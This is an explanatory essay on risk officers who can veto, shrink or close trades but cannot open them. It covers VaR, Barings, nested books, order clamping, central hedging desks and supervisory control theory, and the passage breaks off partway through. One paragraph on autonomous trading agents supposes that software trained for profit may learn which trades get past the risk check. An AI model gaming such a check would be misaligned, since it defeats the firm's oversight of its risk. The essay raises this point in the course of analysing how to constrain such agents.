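# Risk officers who can stop trades but not make them, and whether such a veto can constrain autonomous agents

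## What is separated when risk control is separated from trading?

Separating risk control from trading means giving the two jobs to different people. Traders choose positions and earn a share of the profit. Risk officers measure how much the firm could lose on those positions and may refuse, shrink or close them, but they do not trade for profit themselves. International standards call for roughly this division at banks, and many other trading firms use it too.

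### A small book

A book is a set of positions that a firm manages and measures together. Suppose a trader runs a book with $2 million of the firm's capital. She borrows another $8 million and buys $10 million of shares in a carmaker. This is a long position, which gains when the price rises. If the shares rise 1% in a day, the book's profit and loss (P&L), meaning the change in its value over the day, is a gain of $100,000, or 5% of the $2 million. Borrowing has multiplied the return by five, and that multiple is the book's leverage. Leverage also multiplies losses, so a 20% fall in the shares would wipe out the capital.

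The trader worries that the whole car industry might have a bad month, so she borrows $4 million of shares in a rival carmaker and sells them, planning to buy them back later. This is a short position, which gains when the price falls. She uses it as a hedge, a position she expects to gain when another one loses. If both shares fall 5%, the long position loses $500,000, the short position makes $200,000, and the book loses $300,000 overall.

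The hedge works only as long as the two shares move together. If her carmaker recalls a faulty model and its shares fall 5%, while the rival picks up the customers and its shares rise 5%, she loses on both positions, $700,000 in all. The Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, calls this basis risk, which *Calculation of RWA for market risk* defines as the risk that prices in a hedging strategy are imperfectly correlated.

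A risk limit is the most risk a book may carry, stated in a named measure. The simplest measure is size, so a limit might be $15 million of shares bought and sold. But size is a poor guide to how much a book is likely to lose, so firms also use value at risk (VaR), the loss that the book will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. One way to estimate VaR is to apply the price moves from each of the last 100 trading days to today's positions. Suppose the six worst results are losses of $700,000, $450,000, $350,000, $300,000, $250,000 and $200,000. Only five of the 100 results are losses above $200,000, so the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $200,000. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated percentage of cases, counting from the worst. For the worst 5% of days, it is the mean of the five largest losses, $410,000.

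If the worst day's loss were $1.7 million, VaR would stay at $200,000 but expected shortfall would rise to $610,000. A trader with a VaR limit can therefore risk rare, very large losses without using up any of the limit. The Basel rules on capital for market risk have since shifted to expected shortfall. Both figures are only as reliable as the 100 days of data behind them. The economist René Stulz writes in *Risk Management Failures* (2008) that risk management "goes from science to art" when history cannot supply an estimate. He gives the example of American mortgages. Before 2007 there was no record of a housing downturn with large amounts of securitised subprime debt outstanding, so risk managers could not estimate the risk from past data.

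Say the firm gives the carmaker book a VaR limit of $250,000. The trader is using $200,000 of it and could enlarge both positions by a quarter before reaching the limit.

### Why the trader wants more risk than the firm does

The trader's pay explains why someone else has to hold the limit. Suppose she receives 10% of the book's annual profit and gives nothing back in a losing year. Stulz describes a hypothetical investment that returns 25% in a good year and loses 70% in a bad one. If the bad year has a 1% chance, the expected return is 24.05%, which is superb. If it has a 25% chance, the expected return is 1.25%, less than US Treasury bills paid at the time. Put the second version into the small book, with its $2 million of capital:

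| | Good year (75%) | Bad year (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book's profit or loss | +$500,000 | −$1,400,000 | +$25,000 |
| Trader's bonus | $50,000 | $0 | $37,500 |
| Left for the firm | +$450,000 | −$1,400,000 | −$12,500 |

On average, the risky trade loses money for the firm but pays the trader well. A safe trade that earns a certain 5% would bring the firm $90,000 after her $10,000 bonus. If she cares only about her bonus, she picks the risky trade. She also wants a larger position, because doubling it would double her average bonus to $75,000. That would also double the firm's average loss to $25,000.

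The firm also can't wait and judge her by results. The bad version of the trade has about a 42% chance of producing three good years in a row, and by then the firm has paid three bonuses. Stulz points out that even after a single 70% loss, nobody can tell from the loss itself whether its chance had been 1% or 25%. Somebody therefore has to look at the positions before the outcome is known.

Real traders do bear part of a large loss. They can lose their jobs and reputations, and supervisors now ask banks to defer much of the pay of their most important risk-takers, so that the bank can cancel or recover it if the risks turn out badly. This narrows the gap but may not remove the need for a separate check, because people also take ruinous risks with their own money. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than $3.5 billion in 1998, had almost $2 billion of their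 own in the fund at the start of that year. Stulz uses this case, and the large shareholdings of top managers at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, to question how far bad incentives explain the 2008 crisis.

In *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, a review of research on banks, Ellul (2015) argues for a strong and independent risk function because executives have powerful incentives and many different people in a bank take risks on its behalf. But he thinks the board, not the risk function, should decide how much risk is right. Stulz agrees, and concludes that a large loss is not in itself evidence that risk control failed, because the board may have understood the risk, accepted it and been unlucky.

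### Traders, risk officers, auditors and the board

The current international text on how banks should arrange all this is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026). It starts from the board, which establishes the bank's risk appetite, meaning the amount and types of risk it will accept in pursuit of its business. A chief risk officer (CRO) helps the board to do this and then translates the appetite into a structure of limits. Below that come what bankers call the three lines of defence:

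- The business units, including the traders, are the first line. They take the risks and answer for managing them.
- The risk function, under the CRO, belongs to the second line. It measures the same risks independently, monitors the limits and challenges decisions. A compliance function, which deals with laws and rules, sits beside it.
- Internal audit is the third line. Auditors examine whether the other two work, and take no part in designing or running them.

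Much of the text concerns keeping the second line independent of the first. The risk function should have no part in generating revenue. The CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee. Only they may approve the CRO's dismissal, and the bank should disclose any dismissal publicly. A risk manager who used to work in a business line should not oversee the activities he was responsible for there. The bank should set the pay of control staff independently of the business they oversee. This last rule follows from the bonus table, because a risk officer paid a tenth of the book's profit would want the same trades as the trader.

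A footnote on lending goes further. A CRO who sits on the loan approval committee learns useful things, but may later have to criticise a loan he voted for. Some banks have therefore found it better to give the CRO "veto authority only". The footnote describes a practice, not a requirement, and does not cover trading, but the same reasoning applies there. An officer who can only refuse trades never chooses a position, so he does not acquire an interest in defending one. Firms differ on how far an officer's powers should extend beyond refusal.

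### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is the best-known example of a firm that failed to separate these jobs. It collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Barings had authorised him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which should leave almost no exposure to the market's direction.

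His actual positions were very different. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) lists a long position in futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares, a short position in Japanese government bond futures, and options he had sold that would lose money if the Nikkei became volatile. From mid-January 1995 the Nikkei fell, at times sharply, and Japanese interest rates eased, which caused losses on the bond position as well. Hidden losses grew from a little over £200 million at the end of 1994 to £827 million by 27 February, and closing the positions brought the total to £927 million. The whole group had about £350 million of capital.

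Leeson could hide this because he also controlled the back office, the staff who record and settle trades. He put the losses into secret accounts and altered the details of transactions. Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that the bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that Barings had not acted. He added that London had kept sending money to Singapore without checking the requests against any known trading position (Hansard, 1995). Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million of collateral.

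The third line of defence found the weakness about six months before the collapse, but management did nothing effective about it. A better second line alone might not have saved the bank. A risk officer in London with a VaR limit and full power to refuse trades would have measured the book that Leeson reported, which looked nearly riskless. Every power discussed so far depends on records that the trader cannot alter, so separating trading from risk control works only if trading is also separated from settlement.

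Barings is weaker evidence on pay. The official inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives, partly because he declined to co-operate. However, Barings' draft accounts for 1994 show how the bonus problem can look to senior management. The accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after setting aside another £102 million for bonuses, in a year with £185 million of unrecognised losses.

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* appeared in July 1995. According to the Reserve Bank's summary, the Board blamed people who had not done their jobs, not the complexity of futures and options. The report's lessons for management included clear segregation of duties and independent risk management for every business activity.

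Supervisors have since written similar demands into their general rules. The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) gave supervisors worldwide common principles for judging banks' controls, and the committee still lists it as current. Under the 2024 version of the core principles for banking supervision, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors should check that risk officers' duties are "clearly segregated from risk-taking functions" and require larger and more complex banks to have a CRO or an equivalent. All these texts address banks, so a hedge fund that separates the roles needs other reasons, such as the incentives its bonuses create.

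### Books inside books

The carmaker book would rarely stand alone. In a firm of any size it is a child book inside a larger parent book, which has a parent of its own. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* gives the middle layer a fairly exact form. A desk is a group of traders or trading accounts with a defined strategy. It normally has one head trader, and it must have trading limits, a written mandate for each trader and risk reports at least weekly. Each account belongs to one desk only, and the bank may divide a desk into subdesks as it likes. The bank must also name the people who oversee the desk's risk-taking. At the top, the committee wants banking groups to have a group CRO as well as risk officers in the subsidiaries. With invented figures, the result looks like this:

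| Book | Who seeks return | Who controls risk | One-day VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | Head of trading | Chief risk officer | $5 million |
| Equities desk | Head trader | Desk risk officer | $1 million |
| Carmaker book | Trader | Book risk officer | $250,000 |

Nesting complicates the risk officer's job because closing a position in a child book can create risk in its parent. Suppose another book on the equities desk is short $10 million of the same carmaker's shares. The two positions cancel, so the desk neither gains nor loses when the price moves. If the officer for the carmaker book decides it is too risky and makes the trader sell her $10 million, her book becomes safer, at least against a fall in that share, but the desk is left with an outright short position that nobody chose.

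Limits also cause friction. Ellul notes that if the firm's total risk appetite is fixed, giving one unit more room because it has good opportunities means giving other units less. People whose pay depends on performance will fight over the allocation. Limits are also hard to divide, since the subunits' VaR figures need not add up to the parent unit's.

It is an open question whether risk officers who can refuse, shrink and close positions, but never open one, can keep every level of a nested firm within the risk its board has chosen. They may fail if the board wants a hedge that no trader proposes, or if a trader finds a risk that the chosen measure misses.

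The answer might also change when the trader is an autonomous agent, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A human trader faces other restraints besides the veto, because she can lose her job, her deferred pay or her freedom. Leeson was in prison awaiting extradition when the official report came out. Software has no career or savings to lose, so restraining it depends more on the limits themselves. It can also send orders faster than any person can read them, so another program has to exercise the veto. If its developers train it to make a profit, it may learn which trades get past the check.

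Other differences favour the risk officer. A firm can choose what it rewards an agent for, and can penalise it in full for losses that no human trader could repay, which would remove the asymmetry in the bonus table. It can route every order through a single gate before it reaches the market. It can also prevent the agent from changing the firm's records, a control that Barings never had over Leeson.

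## What can a risk officer do who cannot open positions?

The trader of the carmaker book is using $200,000 of her $250,000 VaR limit. Suppose she proposes to double both positions, buying another $10 million of the carmaker and shorting another $4 million of its rival. That would take the VaR to $400,000. What happens next depends on the powers the firm has given the book's risk officer. From weakest to strongest, they are:

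| Power | What happens to the carmaker book | Type of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The officer objects, and she may double the positions anyway | None |
| Refuse an order | Positions stay as they are, VaR $200,000 | Veto-only |
| Clamp an order | She buys $2.5 million and shorts $1 million, VaR $250,000 | Reduce-only |
| Bar new openings | She may shrink the book but not enlarge it until the officer lifts the bar | Veto-only, as a standing refusal |
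| Force a position closed | The officer has half of each position closed, VaR $100,000 | Reduce-only |
| Halt all trading | No orders go out, and the existing positions stay | Veto-only, applied to every order |
| Take offsetting positions | The officer shorts other car shares himself | Breaks the asymmetry |

Traders can add positions, but risk officers can only stop or remove them. An officer who takes offsetting positions is adding his own, even if he means to make the firm safer.

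Halting all trading, though drastic, does not reduce the risk already in the book. It also stops the trader from selling if the market turns against her.

Forced closing adds more to an officer's power than it may seem to, because a veto works only when the trader asks for something. If car shares became twice as volatile overnight, the VaR of her existing positions would rise to about $400,000 without any new order, and an officer with only a veto would have nothing to refuse.

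Closing a position means moving it towards zero, either by selling shares the trader holds or by buying back shares the trader has shorted. An officer with reduce-only authority can sell at most $10 million of a $10 million holding, because selling $12 million would close the holding and open a $2 million short.

### Why firms withhold the power to hedge

The carmaker book is long $6 million overall. Suppose the firm lets the officer hedge, and he shorts $6 million of an index of car shares. If the index then rises 5%, his hedge loses $300,000. The trader will point out that she never asked for the hedge, and he will answer that her position made it necessary. The firm now has to work out how much of the book's result belongs to each of them, whereas before the hedge she was responsible for all of it.

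If the trader closes her positions the next day, the risk officer's short becomes an outright bet against the car industry until he buys it back. He may come to like the bet, especially if it is making money, and he has no reason to judge it more objectively than she judges her own trades. Some banks give their CRO only a veto on loans because of the same worry.

A risk officer who hedges also has to choose what to short. If the firm holds shares in one carmaker and he thinks a rival is overpriced, he can short the rival instead of the index and call it a hedge. Weisberger (2017), in *Thoughts on Central Risk Books & Market Access Rules*, concedes that some firms may give the people in charge of hedging enough discretion over instruments to encourage bets on particular ones. His concession carries some weight because he favours central hedging desks and built an early one at the broker Salomon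 Smith Barney.

Banks also have a legal reason for caution, because European Union law requires risk management to be independent of the business it oversees. GBIC (2025), the joint committee of Germany's banking associations, called this independence a fundamental principle of governance when it objected to the deletion of the word "independent" from a passage in draft European guidelines. An officer with positions of his own would probably not be independent of trading.

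### What an officer loses by not hedging

An officer who can't hedge a position he thinks is too large can either wait for the trader to hedge it or force her to sell.

Waiting may not work, because the trader's bonus gives her little reason to hurry. If the book has lost so much this year that she expects no bonus, hedging won't earn her one, but leaving the position unhedged might if the book recovers.

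Selling is expensive. *Unwinding Stochastic Order Flow* (Nutz, Webster and Zhao, 2023) gives typical trading costs for the shares of large American companies: about 0.30% of the trade because the trade itself moves the price, and 0.05% from the gap between buying and selling prices. That comes to $35,000 on a sale of $10 million. The cost can be many times higher in a falling market with few buyers, which is when an officer is most likely to want to sell. Index futures are usually cheaper to trade than a single company's shares, and the firm can remove the hedge once the market calms. A sale also gives up the benefit of whatever the trader knew about the carmaker, whereas a hedge on the industry removes only the risk she had no view on.

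Some investors hedge a position instead of forcing a sale. Capital Allocators' *Disintermediating Pod Shops*, a podcast from May 2026, interviewed the founders of Dockside, a platform on which pension funds and endowments give money to more than 60 hedge fund managers through separate accounts. When one manager's position was too big for the investor's overall portfolio, a targeted hedge reduced the combined position to an acceptable size.

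A reduce-only officer cannot place a hedge himself, but he can press the trader to place one by threatening to cut her position. He can tell her to hedge by noon or he will sell half of it. She still chooses the hedge and is responsible for it. The threat is weak, though, if she knows that selling would cost the firm more than he is willing to accept.

### When closing a position adds risk

Reduce-only authority also depends on what the firm means by "reduce". Take a larger book that is long $100 million of share A and short $100 million of share B. Each has a volatility of 20%, which is the standard deviation of its yearly return, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. In millions of dollars, each position alone has a volatility of 20. Because one is long and the other short, most of their movements cancel, and the variance of the book is

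20² + 20² − (2 × 0.9 × 20 × 20) = 80.

The square root gives a volatility of about $8.9 million. If the officer forces the trader to close the short, that removes half the positions but more than doubles the volatility, to $20 million, because only the $100 million of A remains.

Whether the risk officer has done anything wrong depends on which measure his instructions use. Gross size is the sum of the long and short positions, and net size is the longs minus the shorts. Stress loss is what the book would lose in a scenario specified in advance. The VaR figures below assume normally distributed returns and 252 trading days a year.

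| Measure | Long A, short B | Short closed | Has risk fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross size | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Net size | $0 | $100 million | No |
| One-day VaR, 95% | $0.9 million | $2.1 million | No |
| Stress loss, both shares fall 20% | $0 | $20 million | No |
| Stress loss, A falls 15% and B rises 15% | $30 million | $15 million | Yes |

An officer who counts gross size would also have obstructed the hedge when the trader first proposed it. Suppose she already held A and wanted to short B, and her gross limit was $150 million. If the officer refused the order, the book's volatility would stay at $20 million. If he clamped it to $50 million, the volatility would fall to $11.8 million, still well above the $8.9 million her full order would have achieved.

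The strength of gross limits is that they need no estimate of how shares move together, so they still work when a hedge fails. If no share moves more than 20% in a day, a book with a gross size of $150 million can't lose more than $30 million that day, whatever happens to correlations. In *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the loss per unit of exposure in one step is limited, a cap on exposure also caps that step's loss. They call the result "intentionally weak but robust" because it assumes nothing else about how returns behave, though nobody can be sure of the largest possible move for a real share.

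Net limits allow hedges but also some very risky positions. A trader could hold $1 billion of A against $1 billion of B and report a net size of zero, even though the combined position has a volatility of about $89 million.

A VaR limit would catch that trade, and it gives credit for hedges, but the credit depends on a correlation estimated from past data. If the estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the volatility of the hedged book would rise from $8.9 million to $20 million even if nobody traded. At a correlation of 0.5, closing the short doesn't change volatility, and at any lower correlation it reduces risk. The same order can therefore count as opening risk one month and reducing it the next, and a trader may reasonably complain that she can't tell in advance which orders the officer will accept.

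With stress tests, the argument is about which scenarios to test. In the table, B is a hedge if both shares fall and a second bet if they move in opposite directions. An officer who judges by the worse scenario would conclude that closing the short in B made the book safer, because it cuts the loss from $30 million to $20 million. An officer who had tested only a general market fall would conclude that it made the book riskier.

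No single measure seems good enough, which is probably why firms combine them. The Dockside investors agree bands with each manager in advance for gross size, net size, concentration and drawdown. But an officer with several limits can find that every trade in a single share improves one figure and worsens another. In the two-share book he can avoid this by shrinking both positions in the same proportion. If he halves both, every figure in the table halves too. That takes $100 million of trading, which costs $350,000 at the rates quoted above. It works only within that book, because a parent book may have been relying on those positions to offset others.

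### How to clamp an order

Clamping means choosing the permitted action nearest to the one the trader requested. In the simplest case, the action is a single number. If a book's leverage is capped at 5, a request for 8 becomes 5 and a request for 3 stays at 3. The leverage allowed is min(requested, cap).

Borjigin and colleagues, who work for trading and software companies, build this into a program that sits between an automated trading strategy and a cryptocurrency exchange. Each request states what to trade, in which direction, how much, and with what leverage. The program allows the order, limits it or blocks it. When they replayed three months of past prices, the program greatly reduced drawdowns. They write the general rule as a projection:

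allowed action = the *a* in *F* that minimises *D*(*a*, requested action)

Here *F* is the set of actions within the limits, and *D* measures how far an action is from the request. Because several quantities can be adjusted, someone has to define that distance. The paper suggests a weighted distance over leverage, order size and the rate of orders. If size has a heavy weight, the program will, where possible, cut leverage or slow the orders down instead of changing their size.

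The risk left after clamping also depends on whether the program checks related orders together. Suppose the trader, under the same $150 million gross limit, wants to buy $100 million of A and short $100 million of B. If she sends the orders one at a time, the first goes through in full and the program clamps the second to $50 million, which leaves a volatility of $11.8 million. If she sends them as a pair and the program picks the nearest permitted pair by straight-line distance, she gets $75 million of each and a volatility of $6.7 million. Both books use the whole limit, but the first is almost twice as risky. A clamp on a hedged trade should therefore treat both sides as one order, or at least let the trader mark them as all-or-nothing, so that she doesn't end up with a position she would never have proposed.

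With a limit on volatility, the clamp can even stop a trader from closing a position. Suppose she holds the full two-share book, which has a volatility of $8.9 million, and the officer has barred any trade that would raise it. She asks to buy back the whole $100 million short. Buying back the first $10 million lowers the volatility to $8.7 million, and the next $10 million returns it to $8.9 million. Anything more would take it over the limit, so the program clamps her order to $20 million. She has to sell some of A before she can buy back the rest.

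Borjigin and colleagues' program can also block new positions, accepting only orders that reduce existing ones, when volatility is extreme or a trader's collateral is running low. If it checks each position separately, it will block a new short in B as an opening, even though a trader who holds A may need that hedge most at such times.

### Desks that may hedge for the whole firm

The alternative is to give someone the power to trade against the firm's total exposure. *Can pod shops channel ‘organisational alpha’?*, an article on Risk.net, traces the underlying problem to the economist William Sharpe, who asked in 1981 whether several managers working separately could avoid choices that hurt the client's combined portfolio.

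Banks' main answer is the central risk book, a trading desk that collects orders from the rest of the firm. Nutz and colleagues report that most investment banks and several large trading firms have set one up. The desk can match an order against an opposite order from elsewhere in the firm, send it to the market, or hold the position for a while in the hope that an opposite order arrives. Matching avoids trading costs altogether. Market participants told a Bank of England review, which Nutz and colleagues quote, that the largest currency dealers match up to 90% of client orders internally.

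This solves a problem with nested books. When another book on the desk is short the same carmaker, forcing the trader to sell in the market leaves the desk with an outright short. If she hands her shares to a central book at desk level instead, she no longer has the position, the desk keeps both the long and the short, and nobody pays to trade.

The central desk still has to decide how fast to unwind its position. Nutz and colleagues derive the best speed as *q = fX + gY + hZ*, where *X* is the desk's position, *Y* is how far its own trading has already pushed the price, and *Z* is the total of the orders it has received. The coefficients *f*, *g* and *h* change through the day. The last term reflects a forecast of future orders. The desk should trade faster if buy orders tend to follow buy orders, because more are likely to come, and wait if orders tend to reverse. If past orders don't help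 predict future ones, *h* is zero.

The desk in this model must end each day with no position and is not allowed to speculate on what its clients' orders reveal. It still trades partly on a prediction, which a reduce-only officer never does.

Real central books can have wider powers. Weisberger thinks a central book that never let its traders act on their view of prices would give up a major source of profit. He wants the firm to record who made each such decision and check whether that person adds value over time. A central book that trades this way is seeking returns, so it needs the same supervision as any other return-seeking role.

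The central book can also become a target for other traders. Weisberger describes a trader who has bought a large block of shares from a client and will soon transfer it to the central book at the market price. If the transfer price ignores how hard the block will be to sell, the trader has an incentive to buy more shares in the market first. That pushes the price up, so he makes a profit and the central book inherits a larger, more expensive position. The remedy is to charge him the estimated cost of unwinding that position.

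Better hedging does not necessarily leave a bank with less risk. Credit Suisse, now part of UBS, opened a central risk book in the United States and then in Europe around 2018. According to Business Insider's *A $100 million trade shows how Credit Suisse is embracing the latest Wall Street trend*, the bank used the desk to win business by taking bigger trades from clients. One was above $100 million, which made some of the bank's own traders nervous. The article lists Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citi, Barclays and Bank of America as other banks with such desks. A bank that can pool and offset its risks more cheaply may sensibly decide to take more of them, so a central book does not replace a limit on total risk.

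### Hedging at multi-manager funds

A multi-manager hedge fund divides its capital among many portfolio managers who invest independently. According to Goldman Sachs Asset Management, a senior group usually allocates the capital, and a central risk function covers both the whole fund and each manager. In some funds, the central function also hedges. Acadian, an asset manager that sells a related kind of fund, writes in *The Systematic Multi-Strategy Hedge Fund* that the central function assigns risk tolerances to each strategy and "may hedge out excess risk exposures" in the combined portfolio.

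These funds hedge centrally for profit as well as safety. Dan Morillo, formerly head of equity quantitative research at the hedge fund Citadel, explained the arithmetic in Bloomberg's *The Math That Explains How Multi-Strategy Hedge Funds Make Money* (2024). Suppose each risk-taker has a Sharpe ratio (return above a safe interest rate, divided by volatility) of 0.75. If their results were unrelated, the fund could raise its own ratio indefinitely by hiring more of them. But if each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the fund's ratio can never exceed 0.75 divided by the square root of 0.1, or about 2.4. With a correlation of 0.2, the ceiling is about 1.7. Forty-five risk-takers get the fund most of the way to the ceiling, and after that Morillo thinks the fund may gain more by spending money on lowering the correlation.

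Much of that correlation comes from exposures that the managers unintentionally share, such as to interest rates or to stocks that have recently risen. Hedging a shared exposure centrally removes it from the total without anyone having to tell a manager what to sell. At Citadel, Morillo was responsible for both the research group that worked on risk models and hedging and what the firm calls the Center Book, where much of this central activity takes place. One person therefore oversaw both risk measurement and a trading book. This arrangement is further from the Basel Committee's separation of roles than a bank's risk department would be, though it isn't the same as holding a veto over other managers.

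Dockside similarly lets its investors set the most exposure they will accept to each common factor, and the system builds hedges to meet those limits. One of the guests on Capital Allocators also warned that large funds use much the same risk models, so they may short the same shares as hedges. If they all have to buy those shares back at once, the hedges will lose money together.

People use the word "overlay" for positions that add risk as well as for hedges. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Beta Overlay, Beta One and Portable Alpha Strategies for Multi-Manager Platform Funds* (2024) reports a trend among these funds to add a "beta overlay" to their managers' positions, which gives investors who want it exposure to the market as a whole (beta). A central desk with permission to trade index futures could run hedges or beta overlays, and only its mandate would determine which.

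A firm can hedge centrally without letting its risk officers open positions. It can run the central book as another trading book, with its own head, limit and profit and loss, and appoint an officer who may refuse, clamp and close its trades but may not propose any. In Acadian's version, one central function both sets the tolerances and places the hedges, so that check is missing unless someone outside the function reviews the hedges. But when the roles are separate, the officer can't place a hedge that the head of the central book has decided is too expensive. He can instead make other books sell, or ask the head of trading or the board to order the hedge.

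## Which rules can be enforced by refusal alone?

A risk officer who can only veto orders cannot enforce every rule a board might write, because he cannot stop prices from moving or time from passing. Control engineers and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules a veto can enforce. They had factories and computer programs in mind, but their results apply to a trading book with little change.

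### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) sets out supervisory control theory, which addresses this question in engineering. The theory describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A machine, for example, might take in a part, finish it or break down. A supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not others, such as breakdowns, which are uncontrollable. It chooses which controllable events to disable based on what has happened so far, but it cannot make anything happen. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a short history of the field, explains that the term is "supervisor" rather than "controller" because engineers usually take a controller to be something that forces. A veto-only risk officer is a supervisor in this sense. The trader's orders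 are controllable events, while price changes and the passing of time are uncontrollable.

A rule divides the possible sequences of events into permitted and forbidden ones. Let *L* be the set of all sequences the system can produce, *K* the set that the rule permits, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. *K̄* is *K* together with the beginnings of all its sequences, so that it includes histories still in progress. The rule is controllable if

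*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

The expression *K̄*Σᵤ means every permitted history with one uncontrollable event added to the end, and the intersection with *L* keeps only the results that could occur. The condition is therefore that no uncontrollable event that could follow a permitted history may break the rule. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can confine a system to exactly the sequences in *K* only if *K* meets this condition. The condition is also sufficient if *K* is not empty and contains the beginnings of all its sequences.

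When a rule fails the test, the supervisor can enforce a stricter one instead. Ramadge and Wonham show that every rule contains a single largest controllable part, which is the least restrictive substitute, though it may be empty. One finds it by removing every history from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the rule, then removing any history from which an uncontrollable event leads to one already removed, and repeating the second step until nothing more needs removing.

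Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the supervisor can shut every door except one that the cat uses. To keep the animals apart, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room as soon as the cat leaves its own. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in. It can't wait until they are about to meet, because the only door between them may be the one it can't shut.

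### How large a buffer does a position limit need?

Suppose a book may hold at most $100 million of a share at its current price. The officer checks the book once a day, and the price can rise by at most 10% between checks. The trader asks to hold $95 million, and the officer agrees because that is within the limit. The price then rises 10%, which takes the position to $104.5 million and over the limit without another trade.

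He could leave room for the price rise. If *x* is the position in millions of dollars, it survives one rise as long as 1.1*x* ≤ 100, so he should refuse any order that takes the position above $90.9 million. But a position of $90.9 million may be worth $100 million at the next check, and the trader doesn't have to sell. One more rise would take it to $110 million. Covering two rises means keeping the position below 100/1.1², or $82.6 million, and covering *n* of them means keeping it below 100/1.1ⁿ:

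| Successive 10% rises covered | Largest position the officer can allow |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $90.9 million |
| 2 | $82.6 million |
| 5 | $62.1 million |
| 10 | $38.6 million |
| 20 | $14.9 million |
| 50 | $0.9 million |

Allowing for each further price rise requires another round of removal in Ramadge and Wonham's procedure. If the trader can hold the shares indefinitely and nobody can force her to sell, the rounds never stop, and zero is the only position never removed. An officer with only a veto can therefore guarantee this limit only by refusing every purchase.

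No real share rises 10% a day for fifty days, and most traders sell eventually. A firm might reasonably settle for a buffer that covers five such rises and expect the trader to have sold some shares by then. But the limit would then depend partly on the trader it was supposed to restrain. Writing a duty to sell into her mandate doesn't solve the problem, because the officer can't make her sell by refusing trades.

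The firm could also change the rule to "no order may take the position above $100 million". Price changes cannot break this rule, so a veto can enforce it fully without a buffer. It is a weaker rule, because price changes can still push the position to any size after the last order. A board that approves a "$100 million limit" should know whether the limit applies to the position at all times or only when an order is placed.

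VaR limits also need a buffer against rises in volatility. To keep the carmaker book within its $250,000 limit if volatility doubled overnight, the officer would have to refuse any trade that took VaR above $125,000, and the trader is already using $200,000.

### What forced closing adds

The engineers later gave their supervisor the power to force some events as well. In *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, Brandin and Wonham (1994) added a clock to the theory and forcible events that can preempt its next tick. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013), including Wonham, restate the model in *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*. No technology can stop the clock indefinitely, but a supervisor can make a forcible event happen before the next tick if one is available at that moment. Zhang and colleagues suggest thinking of forcible events as fast enough to occur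 between two ticks.

Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, drop the clock and let forcible events preempt other events as well. This relaxes the test for an enforceable rule. After every permitted history, one of two things must hold:

- No uncontrollable event that could come next leads outside the rule.
- The supervisor can force an event that stays inside the rule, and forcing it shuts out everything that the supervisor is not forcing.

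A forced sale is the trading counterpart of a forcible event. If the officer of the $100 million book can sell whatever exceeds $90.9 million at each check, then when the position rises from $90.9 million to $100 million overnight, he sells $9.1 million of it, which leaves room for another 10% rise. He can repeat this for as long as the trader holds the shares. The largest position he can allow while still guaranteeing the limit is therefore $90.9 million, up from zero with a veto alone.

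This assumes that he can complete the sale before the price moves again. If each sale doesn't go through until the next check, the price may rise a second time before it does, and the largest safe position drops to $82.6 million. The market may also be so thin that he can sell only, say, $5 million a day. The most he can allow is then $50 million, because a larger position can grow by more than $5 million in a day. If the exchange might suspend trading in the share for an unlimited time, the largest safe position is again zero.

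Forced sales also make it harder for several officers to work together. Vetoes combine easily because an order that needs approval from the book's officer, the desk's officer and the CRO goes through only if it satisfies all three, so each officer's rule on orders holds. But Ramadge and Wonham note that, for supervisors in general, rules that are workable separately can together leave the system stuck. A trader might find that no order would satisfy all three officers.

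Forcing can bring two supervisors into direct conflict. Wonham and colleagues describe a case where one supervisor has to force an event before the clock ticks while another has to disable the same event. This could easily happen in a nested firm if the carmaker book's officer has to sell today to stay within his limit and the desk's officer has to stop the sale to stay within hers. At least one limit will be breached, even though both officers are using their powers properly.

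All of this assumes that the officers can see what is happening in the book. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) considers a supervisor that observes only some events, so it can't tell which of several histories has occurred. The paper gives an example in which working out which events to force in each possible history, then combining the answers in simple ways, fails. An officer who can't tell whether a position is hedged elsewhere has a similar difficulty, because a sale that would be right in one case could be wrong in the other.

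### Hedge before the close

Some rules require the trader to do something. Suppose the firm tells her that she must hedge any shares she buys during the day before the market closes at 4 p.m.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked what rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Because the monitor has no information about what the program will do later, it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards could put it right. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties and sum them up as "nothing bad happens". The rule that a trader must hedge eventually is not a safety property, because however long she has waited, she might still place the hedge tomorrow, so at no point has she broken the rule.

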